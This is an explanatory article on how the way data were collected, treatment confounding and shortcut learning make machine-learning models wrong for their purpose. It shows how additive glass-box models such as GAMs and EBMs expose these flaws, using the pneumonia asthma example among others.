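# Dataset flaws as a source of model error: how models learn the way data were collected, and how interpretable models show it

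## How the collection of data becomes part of a model

A dataset flaw is a property of a set of records that comes from how people collected them and makes a model trained on them wrong for its purpose. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past records and then applies to new cases. A hospital's records reflect disease, but also whom the hospital admitted, whom its doctors treated first, which tests they ordered and what they had time to write down. Fitting does not separate these influences, so any regularity that helps predict the recorded answer can end up in the model.

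A model learns from a set of records called its training set. Each record holds inputs (such as a loan applicant's income, debts and occupation) and a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict (such as whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan). Developers set some records aside before training so that they can test the model on unfamiliar cases. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a loan model built with data on 1,000 applicants: 600 for training, 100 for choosing among candidate versions, and 300 for the held-out test set, which is not used until the end.

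A common score on such a set is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a test set has two applicants who defaulted and three who repaid, which gives six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. If the model predicts a higher risk for the defaulter in five of those pairs, its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk doesn't change it.

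### From an event to a row of data

Before a case becomes a record in the training set, it has to arise, be measured, recorded and labeled, and be selected for the dataset. It may also be treated. The order varies, since doctors measure before and after they treat, and researchers often select cases last. The collection process is everything that happens during these steps. In medicine, most of it serves purposes other than research. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) points out that primary-care records exist mainly to manage individual patients.

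Researchers prefer to keep only patients with enough data to analyse, which can look like routine tidying but favours sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Hidden in plain sight*, using 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many.

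Treatment comes between the inputs and the outcome. If a patient starts a drug after the doctor has noted the inputs, the label describes how the patient fared on the drug.

Laboratory data also reflect decisions about testing, because a test happens only when somebody decides that it should. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order, whatever the result, was significantly associated with the odds of surviving three years. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of them. Laboratory data also vary with the care setting. According to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, an article on the reuse of laboratory data, first-line care produces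 many normal values for a small range of tests, whereas specialists at academic hospitals produce many abnormal values for a wide range.

At the recording step, *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* found that some clinicians were uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances, and that some record systems had no standard fields for the answers. At the labelling step, a diagnosis usually has to stand in for actually having the condition, and Suresh and Guttag note that the two differ more often for some groups of patients than for others. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared automatically extracted pneumonia records with a gold standard. A naïve extraction came close to the standard overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured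 mortality.

### What the model estimates

Write $X'$ for the recorded inputs, $Y'$ for the recorded label and $S=1$ for the event that a case entered the dataset. A model trained to output probabilities approximates

$$P(Y'=1 \mid X'=x,\ S=1)$$

under the treatment and recording habits of the time. What the user wants is usually closer to $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the real condition and the real outcome, for anyone who might turn up, and often under one particular decision, such as giving no treatment. Suresh and Guttag describe the same gap as one between an ideal function from $X$ to $Y$ and the actual function from $X'$ to $Y'$.

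Treatment can make the risk recorded in the data lower than the risk without treatment. Suppose that 20% of a group of patients would have a heart attack if untreated, that a drug halves the risk, and that doctors give it to a random 60% of the group. The heart attack rate in the records will be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%. A model that outputs 14% matches the records, but a doctor who takes that figure for the risk without treatment will underestimate the risk and may treat too few patients.

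van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, state the difference formally. With $T$ the time to the event, $V$ the time at which treatment starts and $X(0)$ the patient's traits at the outset, a model that ignores later treatment estimates $P(T \le t \mid X(0))$. The untreated risk is $P(T^{v=\infty} \le t \mid X(0))$, where $v=\infty$ means that treatment never starts. Their example is QRISK3, a calculator for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers chose people who were not taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) at the start and ignored any statins they took later, so its output falls below the untreated risk if statins work. Yet people who use such models to decide on treatment assume that they are reading the untreated risk, as Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, observe. The same gap explains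 how a pneumonia model could come to treat asthma as a protection against death.

Both quantities are valid. A hospital planning its beds needs the risk under usual care, so the 14% is suitable as long as usual care does not change.

This problem differs from random noise. If a clerk flips each label with the same small probability $a$, a true risk of $p$ becomes a recorded risk of $a + (1-2a)p$. The recorded risk still rises with $p$, so with enough records a model can still rank patients correctly. The 14% contains no such noise. Treated patients did have fewer heart attacks, and better record-keeping would confirm the figure, but the pattern would still be wrong for the doctor's purpose.

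Other patterns come from how the data were recorded. Glucose levels in the records of critically ill patients rose and fell over 24 hours, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work, described in the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, traced at least part of the rhythm to more intensive sampling of sicker patients. That part would have disappeared if staff had measured everyone at the same fixed hours. A rough way to tell the cases apart is therefore to ask what would happen to the pattern under perfect, uniform measurement. The order times in the Boston study fall in between, because they reflect a clinician's judgement about the patient but also depend on local routine.

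### Why a held-out test shares the flaw

Developers normally make the test set by splitting the finished dataset at random. By then every step of the chain has already happened. A random split sends treated and untreated patients, over-sampled and under-sampled ones, into both parts in the same proportions, apart from chance. If $L$ measures the error of a prediction, the score on the held-out part estimates

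$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(X'),\,Y') \mid S=1\big]$$

for the model $h$, and training tried to make this same average small. The test can catch a model that has memorised accidents of its 600 training cases, because those accidents do not recur in the other 300. A habit of the whole hospital does recur, and a model that exploits it earns credit for doing so. A developer who removes the habit's influence will often see the test score fall.

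*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) provides a clear example of this outside medicine. Its models predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, given 59 measured properties of the function. Both algorithms use only whether one value is lower than another, not by how much. Stretching the scale of values unevenly, while keeping the values in the same order, therefore cannot change which algorithm does better, but it does change 23 of the 59 inputs. The models are scored by R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average).

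| Model | Ordinary held-out test | Same functions, stretched |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 inputs | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 inputs that stretching leaves alone | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first model does much better than the second on the ordinary test, and its result of 0.85 gives no sign of a problem. The second model leads after stretching, but it is unclear how far that lead would extend to other functions. When the team also resampled the 24 functions in its benchmark, the lead was no longer clear, though the first model's drop still was.

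More data of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the estimate of $P(Y' \mid X', S=1)$ more precise, and that is the wrong quantity. Tanaka and colleagues used a further set of stretched functions on which the model scored 0.24 with no added training data. Doubling the training set with new unstretched examples raised the score no higher than 0.27, while adding a stretched copy of each training example raised it to 0.58. Suresh and Guttag give two hypothetical examples. A heart-attack model misses too many women because its training data include few of them, and adding more women's records improves it. A hiring model underrates women because its labels are human ratings that underrate them, and adding more ratings from the same source does not fix this.

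A larger model has the same problem, because extra capacity lets it follow the recorded relation more closely. Changing the type of model did not fix the stretched predictions either. The scores of two decision-tree methods fell from 0.83 to 0.17. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) state in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that scaling up has not solved the problem and that large language models also exploit quirks of their datasets, but they take these claims from earlier work and do not test them.

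### Spurious features and shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for failures that earlier researchers had discussed as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and when they changed the positions, it did no better than guessing.

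A formal definition needs two distributions, $P_{\text{train}}$ for the data at hand and $P_{\text{use}}$ for the cases the model will meet. Tanaka and colleagues split the input into a core part $z_c$ and a spurious part $z_s$, which satisfy

$$z_s \not\perp y \mid z_c \ \text{ under } P_{\text{train}}, \qquad z_s \perp y \mid z_c \ \text{ under } P_{\text{use}}.$$

In words: during training, the spurious feature carries information about the label $y$ that the core feature lacks, and in use it carries none. A shortcut is then a decision rule $h$ whose output changes with $z_s$ while $z_c$ stays fixed. The cost follows in one line. Let $\bar h(z_c)$ be the rule's output averaged over $z_s$. Under $P_{\text{use}}$,

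$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

The cross term is zero because, once $z_c$ is known, the variation that $z_s$ adds to the output is unrelated to $y$. Any remaining reliance on $z_s$ only adds error.

Each condition excludes some cases. In the stars and moons example, the network used position even though shape fully determines the label. Position therefore adds no information once the shape is known, even in training, so the example fails the first condition. The second fails whenever a feature keeps some of its predictive value in use, as Tanaka and colleagues concede their stretchable inputs do. Under a broader definition that also covers these cases, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label under $P_{\text{train}}$ and the relation is absent or different under $P_{\text{use}}$, and a shortcut is a rule that relies on such a feature.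 Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Li and colleagues list definitions based on failure on changed data, the lack of a causal link, and fragility under small adversarial changes.

Under any definition of "spurious" that compares two distributions, whether a feature is spurious depends on how the model is used. The hospital a patient attends may be a fair predictor of pneumonia at the hospitals that supplied the data, but it becomes spurious when the model is used elsewhere.

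The strict and broad definitions also point to different causes. Under the strict one, even an ideal learner with unlimited data would use the spurious feature, because it improves predictions of the recorded label. In the stars-and-moons case, an ideal learner might or might not use it, depending on the details of training. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the usual explanation: a network that fits most examples through an easy cue soon has little error left on them, so training does little to make it learn anything else. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network, in which the simple cue inevitably dominates if it correlates with the label as strongly as possible. In Li and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, the network learned colour first and shape later,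 but training on smaller batches weakened its reliance on colour. The training method therefore probably matters where the core feature suffices, but it can do little where using the cue improves predictions of the recorded label.

### External validation

A random split cannot expose a flaw shared by all the data, so the evidence has to come from data in which the flaw is absent or different. External validation means scoring the finished model on data from another place, time or collection process. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a simple example with robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If training always pairs task A with visual cue A and task B with cue B, the ordinary test keeps those pairs and the external test swaps them, so a robot that follows the cue carries out the wrong task. Hospitals usually cannot swap such pairs on purpose, but moving to a new site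 may have the same effect. For example, a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

A drop in the outside score is ambiguous, because the new patients may be older or the scanner blurrier, and either could hurt any model. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this domain shift from reliance on an association that held only because of how the training data came about. It argues that only a controlled change to the suspected cue, with everything relevant left intact, can tell the two apart. The stretched functions meet that standard because the right answer provably stays the same, but few medical datasets allow such a controlled change.

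External validation exposes only those parts of the collection process that differ between the two sites, so a model whose performance does not drop at the second hospital may still be flawed. If both hospitals prescribe statins to the same sorts of patients, a model that ignores later treatment will look well calibrated at both while understating the untreated risk.

Someone who already suspects a particular variable can sometimes check its influence without outside data. *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* concerns models that predict whether immune cells will react to a protein fragment. In its dataset, fragments from one herpesvirus were mostly positive and fragments from the vaccinia virus mostly negative. The model's scores leaned towards the majority label of each source, which the unadjusted AUC did not reveal. On the same test set, adjusting the evaluation for the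 fragment's source, or for the variant of the immune molecule that presents it, lowered the AUC by 0.06. Adjusting for both lowered it by another 0.07.

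## How an additive glass-box model is trained and read

A glass-box model is a model whose whole computation a person can inspect directly. For tables of records, the usual kind is an additive model, which gives each input its own score and adds up the scores. A developer can plot each score against its input and look for curves that make no sense, even without suspecting a particular variable beforehand.

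### The equation

A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $x_j$ is one input, such as age, and $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected label, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability $p$ of a yes. The shape function $f_j$ is a curve showing how $x_j$ raises or lowers the prediction, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The link function $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which the terms add up. For probabilities this is usually the log odds, $g(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log odds can take any value, so no sum of terms can produce a probability below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model of risk, is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line.

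In a GAM, the effect of one input cannot depend on another. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found a case where it does when they modelled deaths from pneumonia. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest risk, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age. An age curve plus a fixed score for cancer cannot reproduce that. Their larger model therefore adds terms for a few selected pairs of inputs:

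$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each pair term is a surface, which a reader can view as a heat map. This extended model is called a GA2M. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GA2M whose shape functions come from many small decision trees.

### How training builds the curves

At the start of training, the software divides the range of each continuous input into intervals, called bins, and treats all values within a bin alike. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 256 bins per input.

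The software then takes a model that predicts the same risk for everyone and corrects it in small steps, a method known as boosting. Each step uses one input to fit a tiny decision tree to the residuals, which are the recorded labels minus the predicted probabilities. A tree with two leaves splits the patients once, for example into those under 70 and everyone else, and applies a different correction to each group. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell trains an example with two-leaf trees and a learning rate of 0.04, so each step applies only 4% of the tree's correction.

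Suppose half the patients are under 70, and 6% of the younger half and 14% of the older half died, or 10% overall. The average residuals are −0.04 and +0.04. Dividing them by $p(1-p) = 0.09$ converts them to log odds, about −0.44 and +0.44, and the learning rate shrinks these to −0.018 and +0.018. The next step fits the remaining residuals using another input. After the last input, the rotation starts again, and age gets another small correction. If age were the only input, its corrections would eventually add up to −0.55 and +0.38, the changes in log odds that turn a 10% risk into 6% and 14%. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, stopped adding trees once 50 more had brought no improvement on separate validation data.

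Every tree for age uses only age, so the trees can be summed into a lookup table with one number per age bin. This reduces thousands of trees to one table per input, and plotting a table gives that input's shape function.

The software repeats this procedure on random resamples of the training records and averages the resulting curves, a method called bagging. It computes error bars from the spread of the curves. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repetitions for their pneumonia model and drew bars of one standard deviation in each direction.

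The software then centres the curve by subtracting its average score over the patients and adding that average to the constant. In the example, the age scores of −0.55 and +0.38 average −0.09, so they become −0.47 and +0.47. No prediction changes, but zero on the curve now means "average for these patients". Caruana and colleagues write that the constant alone would then predict the observed baseline rate, but this is only approximately true, because averaging log odds is not the same as averaging probabilities. Here the constant falls from −2.20 to −2.28, which gives a risk of 9.3% instead of 10%.

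The developer adds pairs of inputs last, after fitting the single-input curves. A method called FAST ranks all possible pairs by how well they explain the residuals from those curves, and the developer keeps the top few. With 46 inputs, the pneumonia model had 1,035 candidate pairs. Its developers chose to keep 10 using cross-validation, which scores each option on records left out of training, so the model had 56 terms in all.

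A person can look through 56 plots, but other models can have many more, because the rotation gives every input a term even if the input is useless. Greenwell's insurance example had 162 terms, 85 for single inputs and 77 for pairs. A model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmission within 30 days had 4,456. To read that model, they sorted the terms by their contribution to one patient's risk and looked only at the top of the list.

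### One prediction by hand

The pneumonia model shows how the terms combine. About 10% of the patients died, and the log odds of 10% are $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$. The example patient is 86 years old, with a temperature above 41.5 °C and a very low diastolic blood pressure, and all the other terms are assumed to be zero. The scores are approximate values that Caruana and colleagues give for their curves.

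| Term | Score | Running total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30.0% |
| Diastolic pressure between 20 and 50 | +1.00 | +0.15 | 53.8% |

The last column is calculated with the inverse of the link function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the running total. The fever and the low blood pressure have the same score, and each multiplies the odds by 2.7. But the fever adds 16 percentage points to the risk and the low blood pressure adds 24, because the blood pressure comes after the fever in the table. Reversing the two rows would swap these figures. For a patient who starts at a risk of 1%, adding 1 to the score raises the risk only to 2.7%. You therefore need to know the patient's other scores to convert the height of a curve into a change in risk.

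The table is the model's actual arithmetic, whereas a post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to estimate what a finished model relied on, and that estimate can be wrong. But the table describes only the model. The score for age 86 is a value on the fitted curve, and it doesn't show whether old age itself causes the extra deaths.

### Why trees show jumps and splines do not

Statisticians traditionally draw the curves of a GAM with splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. A typical fitting procedure minimises

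$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx,$$

where the integral measures how sharply the curve bends and $\lambda$ sets the price of bending. A sudden step needs an extreme bend, so the spline spreads it over neighbouring values. A tree pays no such price, since every split is a step and can fall at any bin boundary.

The difference matters for finding flaws, because human conventions often take effect at exact values. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records. One input measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. The EBM's curve dropped sharply at 332, the average filled in for patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier. The spline could not follow the drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. For systolic blood pressure,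 the EBM's curve dipped near 175, 200 and 225, levels at which the team believes doctors step up treatment. The spline missed these dips, and so did FLAM, a GAM method that favours flat stretches.

Tree-based models can also produce steps where the true relationship is smooth. Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth blood-pressure curve, and the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A step in a tree-based model's curve is therefore a reason to examine the records around that value, but calling it a treatment threshold requires other evidence.

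### How accurate additive models are

A readable model would be less useful if it were much less accurate. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared five methods. For pneumonia, they trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. For readmission, they trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013. The comparison included two methods whose models people cannot read, random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

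| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On pneumonia, the GAM with pairs seems to beat logistic regression mostly because its curves are finer. The logistic regression used ranges drawn up by medical experts, such as age bands, and the GAM with pairs scored about 0.01 lower when it had to use them too. The other gaps in the pneumonia column are too small to rank the methods, because most methods' scores varied by 0.005 to 0.009 when Chang and colleagues repeated the task over five random splits. Their results also weaken the 2015 paper's claim that splines do little better than logistic regression on these data. A spline GAM scored 0.852, an EBM without pairs 0.853 and logistic regression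 0.837.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first on the 137 datasets with a numerical target. They kept a slight edge on the 79 with a yes-or-no target, but the results of most other methods overlapped too much to rank them. The study included no black-box models.

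Results for EBMs depend on the size of the tables and on the model they are compared with. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares an EBM without pairs to XGBoost, a boosted-tree method that can combine many inputs in one tree, on 24 datasets. XGBoost did better on 12 of the 14 numerical targets and 5 of the 10 categorical ones. Jia and colleagues used small tables, with fewer than 2,000 records and 10 inputs, and gave their EBM four well-chosen interaction terms. On numerical targets, the EBM's average rank among six models was 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, came first at 1.63.

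Such pretrained networks are now stronger competitors than boosted trees. On the first leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, tuned boosted trees were close behind the best method. A later leaderboard for the benchmark, in *TabAbax* (2026), covers 99 methods and 51 datasets, and the pretrained model EXAONE-Tabular wins 87% of its pairwise comparisons there. An EBM is probably still a fair match for boosted trees on small tables, but it may be somewhat less accurate than the best pretrained models. All these benchmarks score models on held-out parts of the same datasets, so part of any lead may come from flaws that the training and held-out parts share.

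### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose a dataset contains the same input twice, under two names. For any curve $h$,

$$f_1(x) + f_2(x) = \big[f_1(x) + h(x)\big] + \big[f_2(x) - h(x)\big].$$

Infinitely many pairs of curves therefore give identical predictions, including pairs in which one curve is flat. If the inputs are only correlated, the curves are more constrained, but the data may still provide little evidence about how to divide an effect between the inputs. The division then depends on the training algorithm.

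An EBM trains on its inputs in rotation, which tends to spread an effect over all the inputs that could carry it. Chang and colleagues built a variant that gives each new tree to whichever input reduces the error most. This concentrates the effect on a few strong inputs. They trained both models and a spline GAM to predict who would reoffend in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The AUC was 0.743 for the EBM and the spline GAM and 0.745 for the variant. Race had a strong effect in the spline GAM, a visible effect in the EBM and almost none in the variant. An auditor who had only the variant might conclude that race played no part, even though other inputs correlated with race could be carrying its influence.

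The choice can also affect accuracy for small groups. On census income data, the variant's prediction error was 5% higher than the EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category. The COMPAS results show a similar pattern for Asian defendants and the opposite pattern for Native Americans, but those groups had 31 and 11 members, too few to support a conclusion.

A flat curve is weak evidence that an input is harmless. Removing the input may not help either, because the retrained model can use correlated inputs instead.

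### When the model leaves out an interaction

A single curve can also mislead when an input has different effects in different groups, because the curve averages over them. The 2026 study of conditional effects shows this with artificial data, where the right answer is known. In one test, the target contains $2\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ when another input, $x_2$, is positive and $2\cos(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ when it is negative, and each case covers half the data. When $x_2$ is positive, the effect of $x_3$ rises over its whole range, from −1 to 1. When $x_2$ is negative, the effect peaks at $x_3 = 0$. The average of these two curves is highest at $x_3 = 0.5$, which is wrong for both groups. The GAM explained 73% of the variation in the target, and the GAM with pairs explained 98%.

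In another test, the target contained the product $\log|x_2|\,\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$. The sine is negative as often as it is positive, so the effect of $x_2$ cancels out on average. The GAM's curve for $x_2$ was therefore nearly flat, although $x_2$ strongly affected the target in almost every case.

Pair terms recover the accuracy but make the model harder to read. In an EBM trained to predict hourly bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven surfaces, so the change in the prediction between 8 and 10 in the morning depends on several other inputs. On most working days, the prediction falls by between 257 and 430 rentals over those two hours.

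*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes a compromise called a conditionally additive local model (CALM). A CALM can have several curves for one input, each with a condition for when it applies. For the bicycle data, it has one curve for the hour on working days and another for the hour on days off. At 8 in the morning, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A plain GAM would blend the two curves into one.

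Conditional curves are easy to misread at the points where they switch. In the bicycle model, the effect of temperature switches to a different curve between 6 and 7 in the morning, so moving from 6 to 7 raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows. The plot marks the switch with a dotted line, but a reader has to know what the line means. A CALM is also less accurate than an EBM with pairs on 8 of the 14 numerical targets. In a small trial, 25 people answered only 54% of questions about the hour correctly with CALM's curves, though they did better than with a curve and heat maps, where they answered 34% correctly. The trial did not balance the order of the two conditions across participants, so practice may account for some of the difference.

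### What refitting can settle

Retraining the model on resampled records can address some of these doubts by showing whether a feature of a curve depends on a handful of cases. The pneumonia model's risk dips above age 100, but the dataset has very few patients over 95 and the error bars there are wide enough to fit a flat line, so Caruana and colleagues attribute the dip to overfitting. The error bars are much narrower around a small jump at age 67, so the jump is less likely to be due to chance.

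Resampling can also show how stable the choice of interactions is. Jia and colleagues used FAST to pick eight pairs of inputs using 500 records, then repeated the selection with 100 to 400 records. Only 55% to 60% of the pairs matched, so the heat maps a developer inspects may depend partly on which records were sampled. CALM's structure changed less. For 77% of inputs, the fits to five overlapping training sets all agreed on whether the input needed more than one curve. However, any two of those sets shared three quarters of their records, so this was a mild test of stability.

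Error bars from resampling describe only one algorithm, and an algorithm that always smooths will smooth away the same step in every resample. Training a different kind of GAM on the same data tests for that. In Chang and colleagues' comparison over ten datasets, four kinds of GAM had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one set of curves. The team then tested how well each method recovered known curves from artificial outcomes. Methods did best on curves of their own type. In the worst case over all types, FLAM and a GAM built with XGBoost scored 54 and 52 out of 100, while the EBM scored 38 and the spline 35. Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, still recommend tree-based GAMs. They added up ranks on six properties, one of which favors models that use many inputs. Their advice is reasonable for somebody hunting for flaws, since a false step takes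 an hour to check and a missed one may stay in the model. The case for EBMs is weaker when the goal is to estimate the true shape of an effect.

A third kind of refit adds or removes an input. If the curve for age changes when the developer removes the input that counts a patient's other diseases, the two inputs were sharing an effect. If the curve stays the same, the other inputs in the table probably don't explain its shape, though something nobody recorded still could.

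Refitting the model on the same records cannot explain why a stable pattern exists. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, since many patients in the 1990s retired at about 65, which may have changed their insurance and how soon they sought care. They suggest that a second jump, at 86, may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact. More resampling could help rule out an artefact, but it cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of treatment, because every resample contains the same doctors' decisions.

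## Treatment that changes the recorded outcome

Doctors give more care to patients who seem to be in more danger, and care that works keeps some of them alive. A dangerous condition can therefore look harmless in the records, or even protective. This is confounding by treatment, in which the recorded outcome mixes the effect of the condition with the effect of the treatment it prompts. The best-known example in machine learning comes from a 1990s pneumonia project.

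### The asthma rule

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and Caruana and colleagues add that it is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Neural networks, whose calculations are hard for a person to follow, predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The investigators also tried a less accurate method that learns readable if-then rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This contradicted medical sense but matched the data. According to the investigators, doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment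 brought their death rate below that of other patients.

If the rules contained this pattern, the neural networks almost certainly did too. The investigators knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without asthmatics or without the asthma input. But they had found the problem by reading a different model, and they had no way to list what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network's predictions might lead to their being sent home. The investigators therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

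Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, in which 1,542 of 14,199 patients (10.86%) died. The model again gave asthma a negative score. It also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the project's original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating further.

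Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, report the size of the effects in the project's pneumonia data. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, asthma lowers the predicted risk to 8.9%. The paper also reports that every patient in the data was admitted to one of 78 American hospitals in 1987 or 1988. The data therefore do not show how an asthmatic with pneumonia fares at home, although the project wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to send home.

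### How treatment enters the recorded risk

Let $x$ stand for a patient's inputs and $t$ for a treatment. The risk that a model learns from the records is

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,t).$$

The first factor is the share of such patients who receive each treatment, which depends on the doctors. The second is the death rate among those who receive each treatment.

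Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under usual care and 6% die in intensive care, and that doctors send a random 95% of them to intensive care. Their recorded risk of death is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7%. If 11% of other patients die under usual care, asthma appears protective. An additive model would give asthma a score of about −0.54 on the log-odds scale, relative to the other patients. If both groups received usual care, the score would be about +0.70.

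The sign of asthma's score depends on the share of asthmatics the hospital sends to intensive care. If doctors sent only 30%, the recorded risk for asthmatics would be 15.8%, and asthma would appear to raise risk. If they sent more than 64%, it would appear to lower risk. Two hospitals with identical patients and equally good treatment could therefore produce models whose asthma scores have opposite signs.

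The 6.7% death rate for asthmatics is the right number for insurers, because they do not decide what care their customers receive. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers for this reason, but in need of repair for hospital admissions. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs intensive care would rank asthmatics below everyone else. If it then gave them usual care, 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 67.

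Recording the treatment and comparing treated with untreated patients solves the problem in the example only because chance decided who missed intensive care. In a real hospital, the 5% who stay on an ordinary ward may be the mildest cases. If 2% of them die, against 6% in intensive care, the comparison makes intensive care appear to triple the risk. The formula still holds arithmetically, but $P(\text{death}\mid x,t)$ is no longer the risk that a typical asthmatic would face under treatment $t$. Estimating that risk requires records of whatever the doctors took into account when choosing the treatment.

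Sometimes the records include no untreated patients for comparison. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital where every patient admitted with certain heart conditions gets daily aspirin. If the staff always follow this policy, the hospital's records can't show what happens to such patients without aspirin, no matter how many records there are.

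### Does intensive care explain the asthma pattern?

The intensive-care explanation is the investigators' interpretation. The 2015 analysis could not test it because none of the 46 inputs records what treatment a patient received. Caruana's later accounts differ from the first. In the 2017 talk, he adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. In the journal interview, he cites early care-seeking and high-quality care but does not mention intensive care.

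The reason for asthmatics' lower risk matters for a triage tool. If they come to hospital earlier, with milder pneumonia, some of the lower risk is already present when they arrive, and a doctor can legitimately use it when deciding whether to admit them. Any reduction that comes from intensive care disappears if the doctor withholds that care.

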